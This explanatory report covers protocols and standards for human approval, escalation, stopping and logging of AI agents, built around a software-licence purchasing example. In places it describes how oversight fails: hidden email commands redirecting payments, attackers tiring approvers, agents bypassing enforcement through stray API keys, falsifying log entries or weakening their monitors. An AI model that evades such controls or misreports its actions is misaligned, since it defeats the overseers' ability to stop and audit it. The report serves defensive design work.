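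An offline check also cannot show whether the company has since revoked the manager's key, whether the log operator showed other people a different log, or whether the payment actually happened. The company's directory of approvers, not the receipt, links a key to a person. If the approval service alone controlled that directory, it could register its own key under the manager's name. Schrock therefore requires either the company to sign the directory or a second party to vouch for each new entry.

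Software for these checks exists, but it needs more independent testing. Schrock reports that the three reference programs agree but come from the same repository. A separately written program passed 164 published test cases in July, before the draft took its current form. Formal models also show that no agent can approve its own action under their assumptions, but they don't cover the approver's device or the directory.

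Schrock considers the most serious risk to be that the manager signs one order while her screen shows another. The signature would be valid and the receipt would pass all six steps. The software on her device must therefore build the display from the exact data that it hashes. For large transactions, the amount and the recipient must also appear on a second screen that the approval service does not control. Even then, the receipt cannot prove that she understood what she saw.

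CHEQ and the receipts could be used together, since CHEQ describes how to reach the manager and the receipts describe what she signs. In a related draft, Schrock (2026) mentions a CHEQ-style exchange as one way to get a missing approval.

### Consent in advance, within limits

The payments industry is working on a different arrangement, in which the user sets limits once and the agent buys within them. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced work by two groups on 28 April. A new working group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how users delegate actions to agents. The existing payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases that an agent initiates.

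The payments group starts from two contributions, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard developed with Google for recording what a user has authorised. AP2 records the user's consent in tamper-evident "mandates". According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, a mandate becomes "closed" when the checkout is final, and then records the user's or agent's authorisation for a specific amount and checkout.

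The words "or of the agent" distinguish AP2 from CHEQ and the receipts. If the user is present, she approves the final purchase. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2 of AP2 added "Human Not Present" payments, in which the agent completes the purchase on instructions the user authorised earlier. Google's example is buying scarce goods the moment they go on sale, when waiting for a person to approve would mean missing them. Version 0.2 is a pre-release that the alliance's members will review and develop further.

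Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that an agent needs a verifiable identity, that the user has to set clear limits, and that every action must trace back to a person who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time. In September he described work on the mechanisms for this as still to be done. He also cites forecasts of 3 to 5 trillion dollars in agent-driven commerce by 2030. Google, Mastercard and Visa have an interest in those purchases going through, and customers can abandon a purchase each time they are asked to confirm it.

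### The licence renewal both ways

Suppose the manager approves the design program's renewal at 4,800 euros under the receipts protocol. In the other version, she signs a mandate that lets the agent renew it for up to 5,000 euros.

| What happens | Approval of the exact order | Consent in advance, up to 5,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor raises the price to 4,950 euros before the order goes out | Her signature no longer fits the order, so the agent has to ask again | The agent pays 4,950 euros without asking |
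| The vendor raises the price to 5,100 euros | The agent has to ask again, and she can accept the new price | The purchase is outside the limit and needs new consent |
| Tax of 20% brings the total to 5,760 euros | She sees the total if the order includes tax | The outcome depends on whether the limit includes tax |
| The agent sends the payment twice | A system that has recorded the approval as used rejects the repeat | Both payments fit a limit on each purchase |
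| She is on a six-hour flight | Her fifteen minutes run out and the offer may lapse | The purchase goes ahead |

Under exact approval, the agent has to ask again after any change, even if the price falls to 4,700 euros and the manager would be unlikely to object. Under CHEQ, the manager confirms an object that contains the price, but CHEQ does not explain what the procurement system should do if the vendor changes the price between her confirmation and the order. She could at least use the signed object as evidence in a dispute.

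A user who consents to a payment in advance has to anticipate what could go wrong when setting the limit. If the mandate fixes an amount but not a vendor, a hidden command in an email could make the agent pay 4,800 euros to someone else within the limit. If the user approves the exact payment instead, they have a chance to notice the unfamiliar vendor, though a changed bank account number is easy to miss.

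Preventing the duplicate payment requires a limit on total spending, and every company that handles a payment has to know how much the agent has already spent. A draft framework from EMVCo, the technical body that manages the EMV card specifications, proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where merchants, card issuers and others can look up what the consumer has authorised, including cumulative budgets. If such a service recorded the first 4,800 euros against a total of 5,000, the second payment would exceed the budget. The draft, which was open for comment until 30 September 2026, only prepares for possible specifications. It covers card payments, so it would not help if the company paid by bank transfer.

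The two approaches can also be combined. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* reports that merchants can use the record of an agent's instructions to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. For example, a vendor might accept the usual renewal on the mandate alone but ask the manager to confirm an order for forty extra licences.

### People who approve too much stop reading

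A manager can easily read a single request to renew a licence properly. If a company's agents make a thousand purchases a day, reviewing each one for thirty seconds would take more than eight hours. Schrock argues that approvers then begin to rubber-stamp requests, and calls this the usual way human approval fails at high volume. This is plausible and related to automation bias. But he cites no study and gives no figures, so his draft cannot be used to estimate how many requests a day a manager can handle before her approvals lose their value. Rosenberg and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

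Signed approvals can leave the approver worse off. If a manager approves an agent's purchase without reading the request, her signature verifies just as well as if she had read it carefully. If the purchase turns out to be a fraud, the company has strong evidence that she approved it but no evidence of whether she had a realistic chance to check it.

ITU's 2025 report *AI Standards for Global Impact* warns of attacks that target the cognitive limits of the people who oversee agents. For instance, an attacker who controls an agent could send dozens of harmless requests to the person who approves its actions before sending a harmful one.

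Schrock suggests three measurements that a company could make itself:

- **Time to sign.** If the manager signs most orders within two seconds, she is not comparing the price with the quotation.
- **Share of refusals.** An approver who never refuses may be seeing only good orders, or may not be reading them. This figure alone cannot distinguish between the two.
- **Deliberate mismatches.** With the approvers' consent, the company occasionally shows them details that differ from the real order and counts how many sign anyway.

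The mismatch test would be the most informative because it measures whether people detect errors. It is also the hardest to run, since approvers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. All three measurements are advice to companies, not part of the protocol.

### Reserving approval for the actions that need it

The usual answer to fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Schrock requires companies to limit signed approval to rare, high-risk actions and advises them to manage the rest with automatic rules, such as spending thresholds, lists of permitted vendors and limits on how fast an agent may spend. If such rules handled 98% of the thousand purchases, the manager would have twenty to read, which would take ten minutes. The ITU report also recommends automating low-risk decisions and keeping human validation for high-risk ones, with thresholds that adjust to risk, confidence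 and context.

Confidence is a questionable criterion if it means the model's own confidence. In the bank transfer that went wrong, nothing suggests that the model doubted the account number it had made up. Schrock's protocol allows an agent to state its reasons for referring an action to a person, but forbids companies from relaxing a threshold because of those reasons.

An amount alone is a poor threshold too. An agent can stay below it, deliberately or not, by splitting one purchase into several. Some of the most harmful actions also involve no payment. If a fraudster persuades the agent to change a vendor's bank details, no money moves immediately, but every later payment to that vendor goes to the wrong account. Schrock lists changes to payment recipients among the irreversible operations that agents can now perform, alongside releasing payments and deleting data. A company would therefore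 do better to require approval for certain kinds of action regardless of the amount, and to add a spending limit for the rest.

### Who sets the threshold

Under CHEQ, the service that receives the request decides whether to ask for human approval. The user can set the service's policy, for example by ticking a box on an airline's website to require confirmation for any flight over 100 dollars, or the service can set its own. An airline that sets its own policy has a commercial reason to ask rarely, while a bank that has to refund fraudulent transfers has a reason to ask often.

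In Schrock's protocol, a written policy sets the threshold, and each approval refers to the exact version of that policy. In his example, a payment of 2.4 million dollars falls under a policy for transfers over 100,000 and needs two approvers. If the company changes the policy while a request is open, the old approval no longer counts. The FIDO Alliance wants the user to set the limits, although the merchant may ask for more.

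None of these documents sets a threshold that everyone must use. The figures of 100 dollars and 100,000 are examples. The ITU report calls for thresholds without proposing any, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set one either. The Spanish data protection authority's "rule of 2", which depends on what an agent reads, can access and can do, comes closest to a general test, but it is data protection guidance and would not normally cover a company's software purchases. A company could follow both Internet-Drafts and let its agents spend 50,000 euros without asking anyone, if its own policy did not class this as high-risk.

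A single standard threshold would not suit every company, because 5,000 euros is a large sum for a small firm and a trivial one for an airline. A standard could instead require companies to write down their own thresholds, name the person responsible for them and check whether approvers still read what they sign. It could also define how a service tells an agent its threshold in advance. CHEQ has no message for this, so if the purchasing company requires approval above 5,000 euros and the payment firm above 1,000, the agent gets no notice of the lower limit until the payment firm holds the 4,800 euros and asks for the manager's approval.

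## Escalating to a human, and stopping a running agent

Approval protocols cover actions an agent has not yet taken. Stopping an agent in the middle of a task takes more steps. A person or system has to notice the problem, the agent has to pause while a person decides what to do, and the decision has to reach every service the agent is using.

Sato (2026) sets out most of this sequence in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, an Internet-Draft whose seventh revision is dated 5 September 2026. It is one author's proposal, not IETF policy, and the IETF lists the June version as an individual draft that is not on any track to publication. Tom Sato works for MyAuberge, a Japanese company whose booking system is one of his examples.

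Sato wants to prevent three failures. An agent may exceed its authority, get stuck without telling anyone, or keep working after the company has called off the task. He calls the third "ghost execution". An example would be the purchasing agent renewing the design program a day after the company had switched to a competitor's.

The draft is far from finished. It relies on seven other drafts by Sato, on matters such as how an agent declares its intentions. The fifth revision was also missing several sections, including everything on what happens when nobody answers, and Sato restored them in the sixth.

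### What triggers an escalation

HEM places an enforcement component between the agent and whatever the agent would change. The agent submits each action to this component, which checks it against the company's policy. The component pauses the agent and calls a person under any of ten conditions.

| Trigger | Possible case for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| A policy requires a person's decision | The vendor is new |
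| The agent declares that it needs help | It cannot tell whether the price includes tax |
| The situation reaches a preset threshold | Two payment requests go to one vendor within an hour |
| The wider task is no longer active | The company has dropped the design program |
| The laws of two countries conflict | One requires the company to keep a record that the other requires it to delete |
| The agent finds evidence of an absolutely prohibited harm | A supplier's files point to child sexual abuse |
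| The agent finds evidence of another legal violation | The vendor appears on a sanctions list |
| The task will probably exceed the agent's resources | Comparing every offer would cost more computing than the budget allows |
| Resource use reaches a warning level | The agent has used 80% of its computing budget |
| The resources run out | The agent has used all of it |

An agent that is wrong but confident will not ask for help, so for the last five triggers Sato forbids the component from waiting for the agent to express doubt. The component logs a discrepancy for later review if it steps in when the agent had shown no uncertainty. Sato has not worked out how the component should grade evidence of a legal violation, so that trigger is hard to build from the draft alone.

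Actions in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations always need a person, and the operator cannot switch off this requirement. If the agent attempts something other than what it declared, the component blocks the attempt until someone has reviewed it. The component also asks for confirmation when an agent has retried an action more than three times, unless the operator sets another limit. The duplicate payment of 4,800 euros is only a first retry, so this rule would not catch it by default.

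None of the ten triggers is a person's decision to step in. Only the enforcement component can start a pause, and it accepts human decisions only while a pause is under way. If the manager spots the second payment herself, she has to suspend the wider task in another system, and that suspension sets off the fourth trigger. Developers may define additional triggers, so a company could build a stop button, but another company might build it differently. The lack of a standard way for a person to start a pause is a serious gap, because Sato presents HEM as a technical specification for the oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, including the "stop" function.

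### The agent's state while it waits

During the pause, the component blocks every action that would change anything, whatever permissions the agent holds. The agent can still read the current state and the log, and plan its next steps. It must not be able to contact the people who are deciding except through the component, since it might otherwise lobby them by email. Sato contradicts himself on whether the agent may know who these people are. One passage keeps the list secret from the agent, while another appears to let it ask whom the component has notified.

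Sato contrasts HEM with CHEQ, in which he says the agent chooses whether to ask for confirmation. This is unfair, because in CHEQ the service holds the order and requests the confirmation. HEM differs in freezing the agent's whole session rather than holding one order. Sato suggests using CHEQ to deliver HEM's requests, although the CHEQ draft by Rosenberg and colleagues has expired.

The request shows the manager what the agent was trying to do, how confident it claimed to be and what it could do next if she approved. If the request offers a choice, it must list two to five options in random or alphabetical order. Each option needs a plain statement of its consequences and whether they are reversible. For example, the statement can be "This action will delete the booking record", but without the word "unfortunately". Sato is concerned that an agent could influence the decision through the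 wording of the options.

### What the person can decide

The manager has six possible answers:

- approve the action
- approve it with constraints, such as a price cap that applies for an hour
- redirect the agent to a different action, such as asking the vendor for a new quotation
- terminate the session
- defer the decision, once per person and for no longer than the original waiting time
- approve more resources, which is possible only for the three resource triggers.

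This list does not include a simple "no". The draft allows a refusal only when the component has asked for clarification or confirmation before an action, and Sato notes that its status is unsettled. In other cases, a manager who wants to block one payment but let the agent continue its other work has to name an alternative action or end the session.

The component also checks the action against the company's policy again after she approves it, so she cannot use HEM to let through a payment that the policy forbids. It rejects her decision to terminate the session unless she enters a reason that includes a safety or risk basis. The agent is already paused, so it can do no further damage while she types. But the rule is awkward if she is ending the session only because the company has changed its plans.

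She signs her decision, but her signature covers the request's identifier and not the details of the order. An auditor must also verify the component's signature on the original request to confirm what she approved. With Schrock's receipts, her signature covers a fingerprint of the order itself, which is simpler to check.

HEM also tries to detect approvers who have stopped reading. Before it accepts an approval, the component calculates a "Human Readiness Score" from five values between 0 and 1. With the default weights, the formula is:

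Score = 0.25 × response time + 0.20 × variety of decisions + 0.20 × written reasons + 0.20 × session length + 0.15 × emotional signals

Suppose the manager has just started work and shows no signs of stress, so the last two values are 1. She approves ten requests in a row, each in under three seconds, without writing any of the recommended reasons, so the other values are 0. Her score is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. This is below the default floor of 0.40, and her speed counts as a second warning sign, so the component rejects her approvals for the next 30 minutes.

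If she pasted the same sentence into every reason box, her score would rise to 0.55 and she could continue, because the component checks only that a reason is present. Sato reports no test of whether the score predicts mistakes.

### If nobody answers

The company lists the people to contact in order and gives each at least 60 seconds to respond. When one person's time runs out, the component normally notifies the next within 30 seconds. With three people and 15 minutes each, the agent could wait about 46 minutes, or about 91 if each person deferred once for the full time. If everyone's time runs out, the component suspends the work by default, though the company can set it in advance to terminate the session instead.

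The company can also configure the component to approve an action when a person doesn't answer in time. Sato bans this for actions that the company classes as high-value and for those that a policy has sent to a person, and any action approved this way must still comply with the policy. A minor purchase could still go through without an answer. Because the company decides which purchases are high-value, a careless configuration could reduce much of the escalation to notification.

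### Resuming or shutting down

If the manager approves and the policy allows the action, the component carries it out and the session returns to normal. If she redirects the agent, it must declare the new action before taking it. The component also monitors whether the wider task is still active. If the company cancels the task while she is deciding, the component closes the session and notifies her that her answer is no longer needed, which prevents ghost execution.

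Termination has three steps. The component first revokes the agent's mandate, the signed credential that authorises its work. If no other session is active under the same task, it also begins revoking the permissions connected with that task. Finally, it runs a closing procedure that the system's designer has prepared. The revocation has to reach every service that relies on the mandate before any of them accepts another call. Sato leaves open how to ensure this when the services belong to different companies.

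### How quickly revocation works

Identity standards offer two ways to cut off an agent without HEM: the company can let its access token expire, or notify each service that the permission has gone. The delay sets the maximum number of further actions:

Further actions = actions per second × seconds until the services refuse the agent

An agent taking 5 actions a second can take up to 3,000 more (5 × 600) before a token with 10 minutes left expires. Many may be harmless look-ups, but some could be payments. Waiting for expiry also works only if the company's server stops renewing the token. A service could instead check every action with the server, which removes most of the delay in stopping an agent but adds 5 queries a second for each agent, and no agent could continue if the server failed.

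API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, gives the example of a user who loses their job forty minutes after receiving a one-hour token. Nothing in OAuth informs the services that accept the token of the change. The Shared Signals Framework provides a channel for this information. Its companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines how systems notify each other of changes to a session, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page lists CAEP as final since 2 September 2025.

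CAEP does not depend on AI, but it suits agents because it covers "human or robotic users". Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define a "session revoked" event, which the company could use as follows:

1. The company and the services agree in advance to exchange events.
2. When the manager cuts off the agent, the company's server creates a notice that identifies the session. It can add the time, the reason and who started the revocation.
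3. The server signs the notice and pushes it to each service, or the services collect it at intervals. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, list both delivery methods as published internet standards.
4. Each service checks the signature, finds the matching session and applies its own policy.

The table compares the delays for an agent that takes 5 actions a second.

| Method | Time until the services refuse the agent | Further actions, at most |
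|---|---|---|
| One-hour token expires, 20 minutes left | 20 minutes | 6,000 |
| Token expires, 10 minutes left | 10 minutes | 3,000 |
| Services collect notices once a minute | 1 minute | 300 |
| Server pushes a notice | 2 seconds | 10 |

The 2-second notice depends on every service receiving notices, recognising the agent's session and refusing its next request at once. If the agent spreads its actions evenly over five services and one does not receive notices, that service can still accept 600 actions before the token expires. The other four accept 8 between them, so the total is 608 instead of 10.

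CAEP's event definitions set no deadline for acting on a notice. SGNL, an identity company that employs Tulshibagwale, says each service can decide how to use the information. The payment firm could therefore receive the notice and only ask the agent to log in again. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) defines the minimum features for exchanging notices about revoked sessions, changed credentials and non-compliant devices, but a product need not support all three. The purchasing company's contracts should require support for revoked-session notices and set a time limit for acting on them.

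The notice also has to identify the right session. A CAEP notice can describe sessions by a combination of features, such as a user and a company, and it then applies to every session that matches. If the company specifies only the manager and itself, the notice may log her out along with the agent. If the company specifies only the purchasing agent's session, the payment firm may not link that session to the separate token its own server issued.

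Instead of ending the session, a company could use CAEP's event for changed token details to reduce the agent to read-only access while the manager investigates. The agent would then be in much the same position as one that HEM has paused.

Human reaction time usually matters more than message delivery time. If the manager needs 30 seconds to notice the problem and react, the agent can take 150 actions before the server sends anything. Faster delivery cannot prevent those actions, which is an argument for automatic triggers.

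### What the ITU plans

The ITU's focus group on trust and identity may study both the decision to intervene and how to enforce it. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* reports that the group will consider how agents' actions can remain controllable and subject to meaningful human oversight. The group's terms of reference give several relevant examples of possible studies.

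One example, A.2.4, is the oversight framework with intervention triggers and escalation criteria. It could supply a shared list of situations that call for a person, to replace the one HEM currently takes from a single author. Another, A.2.7, is a "control plane" for enforcing trust decisions while agents run. The ITU wants it to specify where a system decides whether to trust an agent, where it enforces that decision, and how a change spreads through a hierarchy of agents. It should also keep the systems involved in agreement, which would help when the purchasing company has revoked an agent but the payment firm still trusts it.

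A related example, A.2.2, would define what evidence justifies reducing or revoking trust. The ITU says A.2.7 covers the necessary "components and protocols" but excludes agent protocols from the focus group's scope, so the group may struggle to complete it. The group could probably describe the architecture and leave defining the messages to the IETF or the OpenID Foundation.

Study Group 17 has two relevant work items of its own. One, X.aaia-sec, is meant to set technical security requirements for autonomous agents. According to ITU-T Study Group 17, it will cover the initial phase, the period when an agent is running, and "security observation", which presumably means monitoring. ITU-T's *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* lists the target date as the last quarter of 2028 and the priority as medium. The supporting members are China's three large telecommunications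 operators, the equipment maker ZTE and the Korean research institute ETRI. The planned scope does not mention a human stop, so someone would have to propose adding one.

XSTR.magAI-behavior, the planned technical report on unintended behaviour, may explain when to intervene. For example, the purchasing agent might have to keep the price low and renew before the licence expires, and it could break a rule when these aims conflict. Study Group 17 wants to treat this conflict like a group decision, with each aim as a voter. The report is also meant to draw on evidence in system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe how their models behaved in tests.

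### Sub-agents that keep running

Suppose the purchasing agent has asked a second agent in the company to compare prices for the same task. If the manager terminates the purchasing agent under HEM, the second agent's session stays active. This is sensible if only the purchasing agent has misbehaved, but if the task itself was a mistake, the manager has to end the task or stop each agent separately.

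The problem is harder when a sub-agent belongs to another company. Sato lists this as an open issue and names CAEP as the likely way to pass on a pause. He also leaves open whether the other company must accept the first company's view that an action is high-stakes. To send the pause, the first company has to know where the agent and its sub-agents are logged in. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define a "session established" event that helps a company keep an inventory of sessions. If each service reported this event when the agent or a sub-agent logged in, the first company would have a list of services to notify. The list would still miss any sub-agent that another company had started without reporting it.

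### Half-finished transactions

Stopping an agent can leave an order placed but unpaid, or a payment sent for an order that the vendor has cancelled. ISO/IEC TS 8200 recognises that some side effects are permanent. HEM goes further and requires designers to prepare a closing procedure for every state in which a session can end. For the licence renewal, the procedure might cancel an unpaid order and request a refund if the payment has been sent. The draft does not define what makes a procedure good.

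The agent cannot clean up its unfinished work, because termination revokes its mandate first. The company therefore needs a person or a separate program with permission to cancel orders. Sato's companion draft covers recovery from operations that fail technically, but not the case where a person stops an operation that works. A CAEP notice identifies the revoked session but contains no instructions about an order in progress.

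### Harm from the stop itself

HEM's default is to suspend the agent when nobody answers, but this is not always the safe choice. If the agent is still waiting for an answer when the licence expires at midnight, the designers cannot work the next morning. In a hospital, a pause during treatment could do far more damage.

An attacker who can trigger escalations can also keep an agent paused, so Sato requires limits on how often an agent may trigger them. The rest period for tired approvers creates a similar risk, because an attacker could flood the manager with trivial requests until the component stops accepting her approvals. Sato therefore requires a second approver. If more than 40% of the requests that led to the low score came from one agent session in the last 15 minutes, the component must raise an alarm instead of imposing the rest period.

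This safeguard seems to undo the protection in one of his own examples. A procurement agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the component orders a 30-minute rest when it detects that the approver is now answering in under 3 seconds. If all the requests came from one session, the 40% rule would probably cancel the rest, and the tired approver could keep answering requests.

### Stopping an agent that does not cooperate

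HEM and CAEP can stop an agent even if its model ignores a "stop" typed into the chat, because other software refuses the agent's actions. CAEP works only if the services cooperate, and HEM works only if every action passes through the enforcement component, so an agent with a forgotten API key could bypass HEM.

Sato claims that an agent "cannot opt out" of HEM, but this is true only if the company has closed the routes around it. Some of HEM's safeguards are also weaker than the claim suggests. HEM forbids hiding relevant information from the person making the decision, but at the lowest of its three conformance levels this protection is only probabilistic. An agent can also invent its reasons for departing from its plan. The component can check the agent's declarations against the log, but not whether the agent considered the alternatives it lists.

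## Records and tests that show what an agent did

When a company's finance department finds that an agent has made the same 4,800-euro payment twice, it needs to know why and whether the agent will do it again. Records of the agent's work can explain the duplicate payment. To judge how the agent will behave in future, the company has to test it or rely on someone else's tests.

### What an entry has to contain

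The table shows a record that would let an outsider reconstruct the second payment. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

| Item | Entry for the second payment | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The purchasing agent's identifier and software version | An employee might have made the payment |
| Principal | The manager, on behalf of the company | Nobody knows whose instruction to check |
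| Authority | Token for the design program, up to 5,000 euros; purchasing rule, version 12 | Nobody can check the payment against its limits |
| Input | Vendor's offer of 4,800 euros; no reply from the payment firm for 30 seconds | The retry looks like a decision to pay twice |
| Action | Pay this vendor 4,800 euros for order 7731, attempt 2 | The payment could be a second instalment |
| Result | Accepted, with the payment firm's reference number | Nobody can match the entry to the bank statement |
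| Time | 14:02:40, 30 seconds after attempt 1 | The order of events is unclear |
| Human decision | None required below 5,000 euros | Perhaps someone approved it and the log lost the approval |

Koch and Wellbrock propose a similar list, the "minimum action-evidence bundle", for risky actions that change something outside the agent. They add a reference to the state the agent saw when it decided, such as the version of the vendor list. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent reads an out-of-date vendor record and sends a valid-looking order to a vendor the company has not approved. An auditor who has only today's list cannot tell whether the agent ignored the list or read an old copy. In another example, the agent waits for approval and records that it came, but not who gave it. The purchase may be acceptable, but the company can't prove it. The list is untested, like their four questions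 for placing checks, so nobody knows yet whether it would settle a real dispute.

### Who should write the record

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out or get them wrong. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that agents have weakened their own monitors. He recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim, and relying on logs that the receiving systems write and the agent cannot reach. For the licence renewal, these are the logs of the procurement system, the payment firm and the bank. Biometric Update reports that NIST's October design principles also call for a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter.

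The company also has to keep these logs long enough to investigate problems it discovers late. The TechRadar piece cites Anthropic's statement that a false tip from one of its models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the records of that tip when it was discovered.

### How hashes expose a later change

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and the second payment is entry 400. In a hash chain, the software computes a hash (the short fingerprint that approval receipts also use) from each entry together with the hash before it:

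Hash 400 = H(entry 400, hash 399)

If an employee later changes 4,800 euros to 480, hash 400 changes and no longer matches the value that went into hash 401. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every hash from 400 to 1,000, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the employee's control has kept a later hash. An auditor who received hash 1,000 last Friday will see that it differs from the recomputed one.

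A Merkle tree reduces the work of this check for long logs. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the operator supplies only about 20 hashes, because halving a million about 20 times leaves one. With a simple chain, the auditor must recompute every link after the entry. A Merkle tree also lets the operator prove that this week's log extends last week's without resending the whole log.

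The IETF's Certificate Transparency specification, from 2013, uses Merkle trees for public logs of website certificates. More recent IETF work called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) uses similar logs for signed statements, such as a supplier's claim about what a piece of software contains. A service adds the statement to a log that it can extend but not rewrite, and returns a receipt that others can verify. SCITT does not specify what a statement about an agent's purchase should contain.

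### A proposal for recording people's corrections

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a format for such records. They work for the company Brightbeam AI. They developed CHAP outside the standards bodies and published version 0.2 as a draft in June.

In CHAP, people and agents work in a shared workspace. A program called the coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules and adds the accepted ones to a log. It must update the task and write the log entry together, so that neither happens without the other.

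CHAP's most useful idea is its record of human corrections. If an agent drafts an order for 40 extra licences and the manager reduces it to 14, an ordinary log might contain only the final order. CHAP keeps the agent's draft, the exact change, the result and the manager's reason. An optional field records whether she refined the agent's decision or replaced it with a different one. The company can then see whether the agent tends to order too many licences or chooses good orders but describes them badly, since these problems need different fixes. CHAP also records when an agent declines to decide, so that nobody mistakes it for a timeout.

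Hash links and signatures are optional. The simplest version is an ordered log on a server that everyone has to trust. If the manager signs her own messages, a hacked coordinator cannot forge her approval. Another option is to place log entries with an outside SCITT service.

Shahid and colleagues provide two working versions of CHAP, in different programming languages, that cover all 39 functions and pass the same tests. But both come from Brightbeam's own repository, and the planned highest level of conformance will require success against an independent implementation. Shahid and colleagues consider version 0.2 suitable for experiments and early pilots, but too immature for formal claims of conformance.

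### What an intact log cannot show

Hashes protect an entry only after it is written, so if an agent records "manager approved" without asking the manager, the chain preserves the false entry. Requiring the manager's signature would prevent this false entry, but Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP cannot detect when a person approves without reading or an agent invents a citation.

Missing entries are harder to find. If nobody logs the second payment, the next entry links to the one before it, and the chain has no gap. CHAP helps when a coordinator drops a message, because the sender still has a copy and can complain, but a sender who wants to hide something will not. The payment also happens outside the workspace, through a tool, and the CHAP log only cites it. The finance department can find the omission by comparing the log with the bank statement, which has two payments where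 the log has one.

A dishonest log operator can also keep two versions, one with the second payment for the payment firm and one without it for the auditor. Each version is consistent, so the auditor and the payment firm discover the difference only if they compare hashes or both get the hashes from an outside service the operator does not control. CHAP logs can also split by accident, when two coordinators lose contact and each carries on alone. The protocol detects the split, but the company has to repair it.

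Complete records conflict with privacy. Shahid and colleagues advise companies to keep sensitive documents in a separate encrypted store and put only a reference and a hash in the permanent log. However, someone could work out a simple value from its hash. There are only 500,000 possible amounts up to 5,000 euros, counted in cents, so a computer can hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random number to each value before hashing prevents this. If the company later deletes the document, the hash can still be used to verify a surviving copy, but not to recover the document.

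### ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard

ISO and IEC have either published a general standard on what AI systems should log, ISO/IEC 24970, or expect to do so this year. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had reached the final-draft stage. The entry for DIN's German edition, *Artificial intelligence*, now calls the international text ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still gives the German version a final-draft number.

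VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the previous draft clause by clause. Routine operation, automated checks of performance or safety, and interventions by people each trigger a log entry. When something fails, the log must contain the error and its severity, the failed operation, and any retries, escalation or recovery. Entries also include the time, the component and, where privacy allows, the user.

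These contents would help with the double payment, because the log would show the missing reply and the retry. But VDE's summary does not mention the agent's authority, its principal or the limits on its token. The draft also does not require a particular format and has only a sample data structure in an annex, so the purchasing company and the payment firm could both conform and still keep logs that no program can match without extra work. Outsiders can have access to the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The company would do best to settle these points in its contract with the payment firm before anything goes wrong.

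The European logging draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970. Smith explains that under the Vienna Agreement, a 1991 arrangement between ISO and CEN, the international committee writes the technical content and the European committee adapts it to EU law. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

NIST is at an earlier stage. It plans to examine how logging should change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The results could lead NIST to update its general guidance on managing logs to cover the origin of data and evidence for investigations.

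### The ITU's manifest and trust scores

A log shows what the agent did, but an auditor also needs to know what it was supposed to do. The ITU's planned "AI accountability manifest", XSTR.aam, would supply this in a signed declaration. ITU-T Study Group 17 intends it to link an agent's identity to its operator's declared intent and to the limits of the agent's work. The manifest might state that the purchasing agent renews existing software licences, uses only the procurement system and the payment firm, and spends at most 5,000 euros per order. If the log then showed an order for laptops, the auditor could compare it with the signed manifest and see that it fell outside the agent's declared work.

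The manifest states what the operator intends, which may differ from what the model pursues. Study Group 17 plans "intent-verification procedures" but has not explained how they would work. Comparing an agent's actions with the declared intentions is feasible, but establishing what a model was trying to do is an unsolved research problem. The manifest is also meant to keep responsibility traceable when one agent delegates to another. This would be its most valuable part, because OAuth tokens can omit the earlier agents in a chain.

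XSTR.atcp covers numerical trust scores that agents would exchange, each with a confidence interval and a cryptographic link to the agent's identity. Suppose the purchasing agent handled 95 of 100 test orders correctly. Its score could be 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.89 to 0.98. If it handled 950 of 1,000 correctly, the score would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 0.93 to 0.96. The payment firm could require a lower bound of at least 0.90, which the agent would meet only after the longer test.

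A signature on the score proves who issued it, but not that the test orders resembled real ones. Study Group 17 also plans rules for combining scores. If three agents in a chain each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain succeeds about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). But agents that run on the same language model may fail on the same orders, in which case multiplying their scores gives the wrong success rate. An agent's score on software purchases is also a poor guide to how it would handle payroll.

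Study Group 17 began work on both items only in June, and neither has an agreed text.

### Monitoring an agent's behaviour

A company can compare an agent's actions with what it expects while the agent is working. One study that the ITU suggests to its focus group would define baselines for an agent's normal behaviour, ways to detect deviations from them, and ways to infer the agent's intent from a series of actions. It would also produce a common data format, so that a payment firm, for example, could report that a purchasing company's agent was acting strangely to that company.

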